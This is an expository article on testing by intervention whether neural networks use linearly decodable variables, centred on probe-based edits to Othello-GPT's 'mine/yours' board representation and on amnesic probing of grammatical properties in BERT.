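# Testing by intervention whether a neural network uses a re-chosen linear variable

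## Probes, re-chosen variables and the logic of an edit

A neural network computes its output through a chain of intermediate vectors. To find out what information these vectors contain, researchers often train a much simpler model, called a probe, to predict some fact from one of them. Sometimes a probe fails on a fact as a person would naturally state it but succeeds when the researcher defines the fact differently. In the best-known case, a network was trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at predicting whether a square held a black or a white disc, but were almost perfect at predicting whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. The new probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the redefined variable. To test that, researchers change the vector in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used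 the variable.

### Activations, the residual stream and linear probes

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a game). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the sequence. Each activation has 512 entries in the Othello network and 768 in BERT-base, a language model discussed below.

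Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention part of the layer, which moves information between positions. MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time, and h′ is the stream after attention has added its output. The stream at any depth is therefore the original input vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. An edit at one layer carries through to all later layers, but those layers can also copy the old information back in from other positions.

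A linear probe takes an activation x and computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. It predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The researcher fits w and b on labelled activations without changing the network, then tests the probe on examples not used for fitting. The vector w is called the probe direction. A variable is decodable if a probe can predict it this way, whether or not the network uses it.

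Researchers often keep probes this weak on purpose, because an expressive probe might compute the variable itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024) give an extreme case in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, in which a whole language model is attached to a frozen image network and trained to write captions. The language model is formally a probe, though it clearly supplies most of the captioning skill. Linear probes also suit the network's structure, because layers begin by multiplying their input by matrices, so a later layer can pick up a variable that lies along one direction in a single step. Even a linear probe needs baselines, and Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same probe to randomly assigned labels and to random representations.

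### Why a new label can rescue a linear probe

A model with three variables shows how the choice of label can make or break a probe. Let c be the colour of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white. Let s be the side to move, again +1 for black and −1 for white. Let m = s × c, which is +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the network's activation is

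x = m v + noise

where v is some fixed direction of length 1 and the noise has nothing to do with the disc. Suppose also that each side is to move half the time, whatever the colour of the disc.

Black discs then sit at +v on black's turns and at −v on white's turns, and white discs do the reverse, so the average for each colour is zero. In symbols, m × c = s × c² = s, and s averages to zero, so c and m are uncorrelated. A linear probe therefore cannot recover c. A probe for m separates two clusters centred on +v and −v, and will be nearly perfect if the noise is modest.

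Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes fail in this way if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Failure here means that no linear probe can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, including the logistic loss used to fit most probes. The proof that equal means lead to failure is short. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, and with a convex loss the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average output. So a probe can do no better on the real activations than if each were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are equal, the probe would then give the same output for every example, which is a constant guess.

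A linear probe for c fails only when the data mix black's turns with white's. If it were black's turn in 60 per cent of positions, black discs would average +0.2v and white discs −0.2v, and the probe could reach 60 per cent accuracy. On black's turns alone, m equals c, so a probe for c works well. On white's turns that same probe is wrong almost every time unless its output is flipped. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, saw this pattern in the Othello network and called colour "a pathological example for linear probes". A similar pattern appears in image embeddings. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used the LEACE method to remove the linear trace of one attribute from a whole set of image embeddings. In all four general-purpose vision networks they tried, the attribute stayed readable among images that shared a value of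 a second attribute.

A nonlinear probe can still recover c if the activation also carries s along a second direction. The four combinations of m and s then form the corners of a square, with black discs at two opposite corners and white discs at the other two. A straight line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, and a linear probe fitted in the usual way gives a constant output. A probe with a hidden layer can in effect multiply m by s, which gives c. Nanda guessed that the successful nonlinear probes on the Othello network did this. If so, they succeeded because the activation carried two linear variables, which the probes themselves multiplied.

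Relabelling does not change the activations. The researcher works out m from the record of the game, and the probe receives the same x as before. But a researcher who tries enough definitions after a failure may well find one that a probe can decode, and a definition found that way deserves less trust than one fixed in advance. This is a good reason to want a test other than more probing.

### Decoding, steering and relying

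People often confuse three claims here. The weakest is decodability, which means that a probe can predict the variable from the activations. Accuracy well above the control scores on new examples is enough to support it.

A steering claim is that changing the activation along the probe direction changes the output as the variable implies. Probing alone cannot establish this. Researchers must also edit the activation, determine the correct answer for the edited state, and compare the edited network's output with that answer and with the unedited network's output.

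A network relies on a variable if, in ordinary unedited runs, it computes its output partly through that variable at the place being tested. Successful steering is evidence of reliance but doesn't prove it. Suppose a later layer reads along a direction r that barely overlaps with v, say r·v = 0.1. In ordinary runs, the value of m along v shifts that reading by only 0.1 either way. Adding 20v to the activation shifts it by 2, which may be enough to reverse the output. The edit would then succeed even though the network normally gets its information about the disc from somewhere else. Evidence for reliance therefore has to include edits that stay within the values the network produces by itself, evidence that removing or replacing the ordinary value affects the output, and a check that nothing else changed along with it.

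Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activation produces more refusals, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not identify a unique mechanism, since other routes through the network might also produce refusals.

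A network is much easier to test than a patient in a drug trial, because anyone can run the same input twice, once with the edit and once without. Comparing the two runs shows what this change to the numbers does on that input, but not whether the change altered the disc's owner and nothing else.

### The steps of the test

The test needs a rule g that gives the correct output for every value of the variable. In Othello, g comes from the rules of the game and lists the legal moves for any board. In language, grammar can sometimes supply such a rule.

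1. Fit a probe for the variable on ordinary runs, and fix its direction.
2. Take a new input on which the variable has the value z, and run the network up to the chosen layer.
3. Edit the activation so that it carries a different value, z′, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with g(z′), the correct answer for the edited state.
5. Score the unedited output against g(z′) as well. This is the null baseline.

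The null baseline is necessary because the legal moves on the real and edited boards usually overlap. Suppose they are A, B and C on the real board, and B, C and D on the edited one. A network that ignores the edit still gets B and C right. It makes two errors, because it wrongly includes A and misses D, so the count after an edit is meaningful only if it is well below two. In the original Othello experiments, reported in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) count errors this way. They take as many of the network's top predictions as there are legal moves on the edited board, then add up the false positives and the misses.

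Matching g(z′) is a much stricter standard than changing the output. Almost any crude edit to an activation will change the output, but a network damaged by the edit is unlikely to produce the right set of moves for a board that was never in its input. The standard becomes less strict as the number of possible answers shrinks. If the output can only be "is" or "are", a network reduced to guessing will match g(z′) about half the time.

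The rule lets the edit test the definition of the variable as well as the direction. In the small model above, adding 2v for a disc with m = −1 should turn the disc black on black's turns and white on white's turns if v stands for "mine", but black on every turn if v stands for "black". The two definitions imply different legal moves on white's turns, so the output can show which is correct.

### Five kinds of edit

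The table lists the usual edits for a probe direction p of length 1. The last column shows how each edit changes an example activation whose coordinate along p starts at −1.

| Edit | Formula | Coordinate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a scaled direction | x′ = x + αp | −1 + α |
| Reflecting a coordinate | x′ = x − 2(p·x)p | +1 |
| Projecting a direction out | x′ = x − (p·x)p | 0 |
| Interchange with a second run, x₂ | x′ = x − (p·x)p + (p·x₂)p | the second run's value, e.g. +0.9 |
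| Gradient descent against a probe | x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, repeated | whatever the probe accepts as the new value |

The simplest edit is to add a scaled direction to the activation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used this edit on a network trained on Othello in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. It pushes the activation towards a value without fixing where it ends up. The researcher has to choose the scale α, and with α = 10 the coordinate in the table becomes +9, a value that ordinary runs may never produce.

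Reflection needs no such choice because it turns a value into its opposite at the same strength. This works if zero lies midway between the two classes; otherwise, one reflects across the probe's dividing plane. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, extended reflection to several directions at once. They flip only the coordinates on the wrong side, so that every probe predicts the chosen value, and then multiply all the coordinates by a constant, which they set to 4. The scaling makes their edit less conservative than plain reflection, which is attractive because it keeps the original strength.

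Projecting a direction out gives the variable no new value, so there is no g(z′) to compare with, and the researcher looks for a loss of performance instead. A loss suggests that the network needed something along p. The absence of a loss is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information or another route through the network can keep the behaviour intact. Belrose and colleagues derived the linear edit that moves the activations least, on average, while leaving a linear probe no information about the variable. Their formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, finds the part that correlates with the variable, and undoes the rescaling before subtracting that part.

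In an interchange, the new value comes from a real run on another input, so its size along p is one the network produces, though its combination with the rest of x may be new. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation, which changes every other variable along with the one under study.

Li and colleagues used gradient descent because their probe was nonlinear and gave no single direction to push along. They define a loss L that is small when the probe outputs the desired board, then adjust the activation x step by step to reduce L. They repeat the edit at each layer from a chosen one to the last, since later layers would otherwise bring back information from before the change. The method works with any differentiable probe, but a flexible probe might output the desired board for an activation quite unlike an ordinary one. With a linear probe for two classes, ∂L/∂x is always a multiple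 of w, so gradient descent amounts to adding a multiple of w to x.

### Removing grammar from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) provided early evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which information a network uses. The researchers tested six grammatical and semantic properties of words in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For each property, they fitted a linear probe to the final layer's activations and projected out the probe's directions. They repeated this on what remained until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent with nothing removed, which is high because the input included the word itself in this version of the experiment.

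| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

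Syntactic dependency was the hardest property to decode, yet removing it caused the largest loss. Phrase boundaries were easier to decode, and removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation of 8.5 between probe accuracy and importance (p = 0.871). The 8.5 is evidently a percentage, because the figures in the table give a coefficient with an absolute value of about 0.09. Six properties are far too few to show that no correlation exists, so I would put more weight on the phrase-boundary result than on the coefficient.

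The large losses should be partly discounted, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base's activations leaves little information of any kind, as the random control shows. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the work for dependency and the two part-of-speech properties. With the original removal method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases. They then tried two gentler methods, which remove only one direction per class. Removing dependency information lowered word accuracy from 94.1 per cent to 79.5 with one method and 86.8 with the other, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT does seem to need the property, but much less than the 2020 figures suggested. Removing the fine part-of-speech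 labels now caused the largest drop, to 65.4 and 71.0 per cent.

This correction leaves the conclusion about phrase boundaries largely unchanged. The old method removed too much, so if the removal still did no harm, that is decent evidence that the last step of prediction doesn't need the property. It is evidence about that step only. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, they found some loss in the middle of the network, so a network may have used a variable several layers before the place where a probe still finds it.

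Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar mismatch using reflection, and they could check their edits against a rule g given by English grammar. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater" because it stands outside the clause about the officers. They hid the verb and edited its activation to carry the value "inside the clause". A verb inside the clause should agree with "officers", so grammar then calls for "are". They had fitted their probes on past-tense verbs, which look the same in singular and plural, to make the edit unlikely to alter number directly. Every layer of the BERT models encoded the clause boundary, but only edits in the middle layers shifted the verb as grammar predicts.

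In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues remove information only after a probe has found it, because they argue that a model cannot use information that a probe reads only at chance. This argument fails for linear probes on middle layers. In the small model with both m and s present, a linear probe for colour performs at chance, yet a later nonlinear layer can combine the two and act on colour. Removal would miss this too. Colour has no linear trace for the Belrose formula to subtract, so the formula leaves every activation and the model's performance unchanged, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the discs. If the label were m instead, the same procedure would remove the coordinate along v.

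Researchers can still easily move, without meaning to, from showing that a variable can be decoded from a network to claiming that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues list this among the common gaps between claim and evidence in current work. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and roughly half of the claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. That figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many authors may use out of habit. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

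## Flipping squares in Othello-GPT with two kinds of probe

Othello suits this kind of test because a short program can list the legal moves for any arrangement of discs, including arrangements that no game could produce. Researchers edited the same Othello-playing network first with a nonlinear probe for black and white discs, and later with a linear probe for the re-chosen variable, "mine or yours". Both edits changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require, so the nonlinear probe was unnecessary.

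### The game and the network

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Four discs start on the central squares, and black moves first. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules for a legal move into three conditions. The square must be empty. The new disc must trap an unbroken line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. It must also be that player's turn, and turns do not always alternate, because a player with no legal move is skipped. After the move, the trapped discs change colour. Discs never leave the board, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

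Suppose black is to move, A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold white discs, and D4 holds a black one. Black can play A4, which turns B4 and C4 black. If B4 were black instead, this row would not make A4 legal, because there would be no white disc next to A4 to trap. If only C4 were black instead, A4 would still be legal, because the new disc would trap B4. So whether changing a disc makes a move illegal can depend on which disc is changed.

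Black and white are interchangeable in these rules, so swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. To predict them, a network only needs to represent whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's disc.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and activations of 512 entries. Its only input is the list of moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that A4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. They trained it on 20 million computer-generated games in which the players chose legal moves at random, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move an equal probability and everything else zero.

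On new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves, which make up a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. Averaged over 1,000 games, this total stays low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

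### The nonlinear probe and the gradient edit

Li and colleagues fitted probes at every layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong.

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Nonlinear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
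| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The probes beat that guess everywhere, because even an untrained network passes along some information about earlier moves. Training the network helped the linear probes little, and their error rate never fell below 20 per cent, for the reason given in the previous section. The nonlinear probes, which have one hidden layer, reached an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained network. On the untrained network they did little better than the linear probes, which is good evidence that they were not working out the board from the list of moves by themselves.

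The edit changes a single square, for example from white to black, in the activation at the last position in the sequence. This is the position from which the network predicts the next move. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the game up to layer 4.
2. Adjust the activation at the last position by gradient descent until the layer-4 probe reports the new colour for the chosen square.
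3. Let the network compute layer 5 from the adjusted activation, then adjust the result using the layer-5 probe.
4. Continue in the same way up to layer 8, and read off the predicted moves.

Repeating the edit keeps later layers from copying the old colour back in from earlier positions, which the edit does not change. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at one layer, and the probe at the next layer showed the old colour again. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the new colour stayed.

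This makes the edit less clean than the test described in the previous section, in which the researcher changes a variable at one place and lets the rest of the network react. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) pictures the network as a grid of layers and positions. A clean edit would cut straight across the grid, so that everything after the cut depended on the edited values. The Othello edit runs up one column, and information can get around it. According to the paper, controlling the board may require edits at more than one layer because several layers build the board and several use it.

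Starting the edit at layer 4, which means editing five layers, gave the best results. An edit that starts too early relies on layers where the probes are still unreliable. The probe's output matches the new board even when the edit starts too late, but the network then has too few layers left to compute the new moves.

The gradient steps are meant to change only the chosen square, but the basic method does nothing to keep the other 63 unchanged. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changing them. Across nine penalty strengths, the average error ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, compared with 0.22 without the penalty, so the penalty gave no clear benefit. The error also rose and fell between neighbouring strengths, which suggests that small differences between scores on this test deserve little weight.

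### Counting the errors

Li and colleagues tested the edit on 1,000 boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. They counted errors as in the previous section, treating the network's N most probable moves as its predicted legal moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and adding up the false positives and false negatives.

Suppose the legal moves after an edit are C3, D6, F4 and G5, and the edited network's top four are C3, D6, F4 and B6. B6 is a false positive and G5 is a false negative, so one wrong choice counts as two errors. The top-N rule always selects as many moves as there are legal ones, so each illegal move selected takes the place of a legal one, and the error on any board is an even number.

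The average errors were 0.12 on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Scoring the unedited predictions against the edited boards gave null baselines of 2.68 and 2.59. An average of 0.12 over 1,000 reachable boards is 120 errors, or 60 wrong moves. Those moves fell on at most 60 boards, so the network found exactly the right set of moves on at least 940. The same calculation gives at least 970 for the unreachable boards.

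The baselines are small because changing one disc usually changes only a few legal moves. Li and colleagues report that the sets of legal moves before and after the edit differed by 2.12 squares on average. The baseline is higher than this partly because some differences are counted twice. If an edit makes one extra move legal and changes nothing else, the sets differ by one square. An unedited network will usually fill the extra place in its answer with an illegal move, which scores two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it missed.

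### Nanda's reflections

Nanda got the idea for the new variable while comparing runs on similar games, when he noticed that some neurons fired on every other move. One neuron in the later layers was most active when a certain square held an opponent's disc and the next square along the diagonal held one of the current player's discs. Which of the two discs was black depended on whose turn it was. This suggested to him that the network might be tracking ownership, and he then trained the probes.

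Nanda took the label from the network's behaviour before he had any probe score for it, which gives some protection against the risk that a researcher who tries enough labels will eventually find one that works. He also mentions an earlier discussion between the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. As Nanda understood it, Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg expected the representation to be nonlinear.

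To get a probe direction p, Nanda fitted a linear probe on black's turns alone. He subtracted its "white" direction from its "black" direction and scaled the result to length 1. He then edited the activation after layer 4, once, with no repetition at later layers:

x′ = x − (1 + k)(p·x)p

A coordinate of c along p becomes −kc. Setting k = 1 gives a reflection, and k = 0 removes the coordinate. Nanda tried values of k from 0 to 16.

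The first attempt used k = 1 and worked well, but later results depended a fair amount on k. In the first case where the edit largely failed, applying it to the activation after layer 3 instead gave good results. He also flipped F5 and F6 together, which should have made G6 illegal. The probability of G6 changed, but the effect was weaker and more fragile than with a single flip.

Multiplying the existing coordinate is probably part of the problem. If a disc's coordinate is only 0.2 on one run, reflecting it gives −0.2, which may be too weak for later layers to act on. Reaching −2 would take k = 10, but the same k would turn a coordinate of 2 into −20. Nanda suspected that setting the coordinate to a fixed size would work better. It may also have mattered that he took the direction from layer 6 but applied it two or three layers earlier, and that Li and colleagues had trained the network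 with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so tends to make it store spare copies of information.

After an edit, newly legal moves did not quite reach the log probabilities of other legal moves. In unedited games, legal moves had log probabilities of around −2 and illegal moves around −11, or about 13.5 per cent and 0.002 per cent. Nanda argues that an edit which raises a move's log probability from −11 to −4 has had a major effect, even though it falls short of the usual level for legal moves. Such an edit multiplies the move's probability by about 1,100, to 1.8 per cent, which is roughly a seventh of the probability of an ordinary legal move.

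Nanda regarded these edits as the weakest part of his investigation. He had no systematic benchmark and had looked at only a few positions, though he says he did not select them for their results. But a plain reflection at one layer keeps the coordinate at a strength it already had in that run, which is not true of most of the larger experiments below. His first case is therefore better evidence about the network's ordinary computation than its sample size suggests.

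### One vector per layer

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even moves. The best of these probes was right on 99.6 per cent of squares. This was slightly more accurate than nonlinear probes for black and white, which reached 98.7 per cent in the same comparison. Linear probes for black and white reached 75.0 per cent.

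Their edit adds a multiple of one probe direction to the residual stream at every layer. They add a square's "mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc into "mine", and its "empty" direction to erase a disc. The edit uses no gradient descent and does not depend on the activation's current value. They used 1,000 test cases and the same top-N error count as Li and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the largest possible share of boards with any error, which is half the average error count, as before.

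| Edit | Reported by | Average errors | Null baseline | Boards with an error, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip by gradient, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 0.12 | 2.68 | 6 |
| Flip by gradient, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 0.06 | 2.59 | 3 |
| Flip by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 0.10 | 2.723 | 5 |
| Erase by gradient | Nanda and colleagues | 0.11 | 2.73 | 5.5 |
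| Erase by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 0.02 | 2.73 | 1 |
| Undo the latest flip by subtracting a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 0.486 | 1.686 | 24.3 |

(A baseline of 2.723 over exactly 1,000 boards would mean an odd total of 2,723 errors, which the top-N rule cannot produce. Nanda and colleagues presumably scored that baseline slightly differently, or on a slightly different number of boards.)

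The two methods are practically tied for flipping, at 0.10 and 0.12 wrong moves per board. This result is still important for the re-chosen variable, because the linear edit could push the activation only along directions fixed in advance, while the gradient edit could push it in whatever way satisfied a flexible probe.

The very low error for erasing may be partly due to a shortcut. Nanda had noticed in his case studies that the "empty" direction for a square overlaps strongly with the output weights for playing on that square, which makes sense because only empty squares can be legal moves. Adding the "empty" direction at the last layers can therefore raise the probability of the erased square directly, without any computation about the board. This can't explain the whole result, because the shortcut wouldn't adjust the predictions for other moves that become legal or illegal when a disc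 disappears, and it would tend to cause an error whenever the erased square was not a legal move.

The last row of the table covers a different variable, whether the latest move flipped a disc. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could also detect this, with an F1 score of up to 97 (F1 combines the share of flips found with the share of reported flips that were real). They subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc and compared the predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. The errors fell by about 70 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the ordinary flip. A variable can therefore be almost as easy to decode as ownership and still give much weaker control over the output. The partial effect is not surprising here, because the edit did not directly change the "mine" and "yours" coordinates, which still encoded the disc's new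 owner.

Adding a vector at every layer is a large intervention, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. If the directions at different layers are similar, and no layer removes what an earlier one received, eight additions move the final activation about eight times as far from its original value as one would. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers, so the benchmark provides little evidence about small edits. It covers far more positions than Nanda's case studies did, but its edits are much larger.

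### Repetitions on other networks and with another score

The result also holds in other trained networks. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new networks of the same size on Othello and on variants with different rules. They flipped and erased discs by adding probe directions, multiplied by 5, at all eight layers, and this again steered the predictions towards the edited boards. They warn that editing all the layers steers the predictions most strongly but may overdo the intervention, and that they had not fully optimised the multiplier.

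Chawla and colleagues trained some networks on two games at once, in one case standard Othello and a variant in which players delete trapped discs instead of flipping them and may play next to any disc of their own colour. The probe directions for these two games had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, yet directions from one game edited boards in the other nearly as well as the matching directions did. This may be because a push along one direction also moves the coordinate along the other by about two-thirds as much, which may be enough when the multiplier is large. A low error count therefore does not show that a probe has found the exact direction that later layers read.

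In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) repeated the linear edits on 1,000 positions. Instead of using the top-N rule, they counted a move as predicted if its probability was above 1 per cent. They kept only test cases in which the edit changed the set of legal moves. Errors were close to zero even when they changed several squares at once, a case in which Nanda's single-layer edits had worked less well.

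The multiplier again complicates the comparison. For each position separately, Lee and colleagues tried ten values from 0.25 to 2.5 for every edited square, and every combination of values when they edited more than one square. If they scored the best combination, as their description suggests, they needed the correct answer to choose the size of the edit. The result would then show that a suitable size exists for almost every board, which is a weaker finding than one size working for all of them.

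### How much the probabilities moved

The top-N score depends only on how the moves rank by probability, so an edit can score zero errors while barely changing a move's probability. Suppose the edit has just made G5 legal in the invented position from earlier, where the other three legal moves already have high probabilities. To score zero errors, G5 only needs to outrank every illegal move. If the illegal moves all have log probabilities near −11, raising G5's to −9 is enough, even though this gives G5 a probability of about 0.01 per cent when it should have 25 per cent.

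The score can be even more lenient when an edit removes a legal move. Suppose five moves are legal before the edit, each with a probability of 20 per cent, and the edit makes one of them illegal. The answer is then the four most probable moves. If the illegal move falls to 19 per cent while the others stay at 20 or just above, it drops out of the answer and the score is perfect, even though the network still gives almost a fifth of its probability to an illegal move.

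With a threshold of 1 per cent, both of these examples count as errors. The near-zero error counts that Lee and colleagues report are therefore reassuring, although a newly legal move at 1.8 per cent, like the one in Nanda's illustration, would still count as correct. Li and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, to compare the whole predicted distribution with one that gives every legal move equal probability. The results followed the same pattern as the error counts, so tiny changes in rank are unlikely to explain the gradient edit's success.

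Li and colleagues measured how much individual edits change a prediction, in what they call latent saliency maps. They took the network's top predicted move, flipped each disc on the board in turn with the gradient edit, and recorded how much the move's probability fell. Kenneth Li gives an example in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, where the value for D4 in the prediction of D6 is the probability of D6 in an ordinary run minus its probability after an edit turns the white disc on D4 black.

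For the network trained on random games, the high values fall almost entirely on the discs that make the move legal. In the row described earlier, where black can play A4 because it traps B4 and C4, flipping B4 makes the move illegal but flipping C4 does not. Li and colleagues found this pattern in their maps, with only the first of several trapped discs contributing. They also found that when a move traps discs along two lines, flipping a disc in one of them does not cancel the prediction. A second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, gave more scattered maps, with high values on many discs that have nothing to do with legality, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves good players prefer.

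### Boards that no game can reach

A probe with 99.6 per cent accuracy shows that an activation contains the board. The edits also show that the later layers can turn a changed board into the matching set of legal moves. Varying the layer where the edits started supports this reading. When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the new board could be read with the probe, but the predicted moves did not change to match it. So the layers in between had to compute the new moves, which the edit did not write directly into the output.

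The network's errors were no higher on the unreachable boards than on reachable ones. This counters another objection, that an edit might work by making the activation resemble one from a game that led to the edited board, so that the network produces moves it learned for similar games. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network could not have seen one in training, or any sequence of moves leading to it. Kenneth Li's example is a board with two separate blocks of discs. This cannot occur in a real game because every new disc has to touch an opposing one, so the discs always form a single group.

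This part of the evidence comes mainly from the nonlinear probe. Lee and colleagues excluded boards with separate blocks, and Nanda and colleagues give one overall score for their 1,000 flips. The two methods performed so similarly elsewhere that the linear edit would probably pass this test too, but the test would be worth running.

The parts of an unreachable board can also be familiar to the network, since every short line of squares on it may have appeared in thousands of real games. The neuron that led Nanda to the new variable seemed to respond to such a line, made up of an empty square, an opponent's disc and a disc of the player to move. Whether a move is legal depends on one line at a time, so a network with enough neurons of this kind could find the legal moves on an unreachable board without using the board as a whole.

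## What the Othello edits settle and what they leave open

Edits on Othello-GPT worked about equally well whether they used the black/white labels of Li and colleagues or the mine/yours labels of Nanda and colleagues. A successful edit therefore did not establish which of the two variables the network computes. The small model from the first section shows why.

### Two labels for the same edit

In that model, c is the disc's colour, s is the side to move, and m = s × c indicates whether the disc belongs to that side. An edit changes a disc but not the side to move, so c changes sign exactly when m does. Making a disc black means making it "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's turns, and both descriptions lead to the same edited board and the same legal moves.

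The vectors agree as well. If x = m v + noise, then x = c v + noise on black's turns and x = −c v + noise on white's turns. A researcher who believed the network represents colour would find that "black" corresponds to v if they looked only at black's turns, and to −v if they looked only at white's. Within one side's turns, the two hypotheses call for the same edit up to the sign of the vector, so no result can distinguish them.

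They give different predictions when the same vector is used on both players' turns. Suppose a researcher finds v on black's turns and then adds 2v on every turn. The table gives the colour the disc should have afterwards, as inferred from the predicted moves.

| Side to move | Disc before the edit | If v stands for "mine" | If v stands for "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | Black | Black |
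| Black | Black | Black | Black |
| White | White | White | Black |
| White | Black | White | Black |

A reflection cannot provide this test, because reflecting along v is the same operation as reflecting along −v, and it switches the disc's owner whichever side is to move. Nanda's case studies used reflections and multiples of them, so their results are compatible with both labels.

The gradient edit avoids the test for a different reason, which is that its vector is not fixed. Suppose the activation also carries s along a direction t at right angles to v, and the nonlinear probe multiplies the two coordinates to get colour:

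f(x) = (v·x)(t·x) = m × s = c

The gradient of f with respect to x is s v + m t. The first term points along +v on black's turns and along −v on white's turns. Using this gradient to make the probe read a black disc therefore pushes the activation towards "mine" when black is to move and towards "yours" when white is. The second term has the unwanted side effect of changing the side-to-move coordinate, which the probe needs to read every other disc. If the real probe works roughly like this, as Nanda guessed, the black/white edit succeeded because it was a mine/yours edit with the right sign for each turn.

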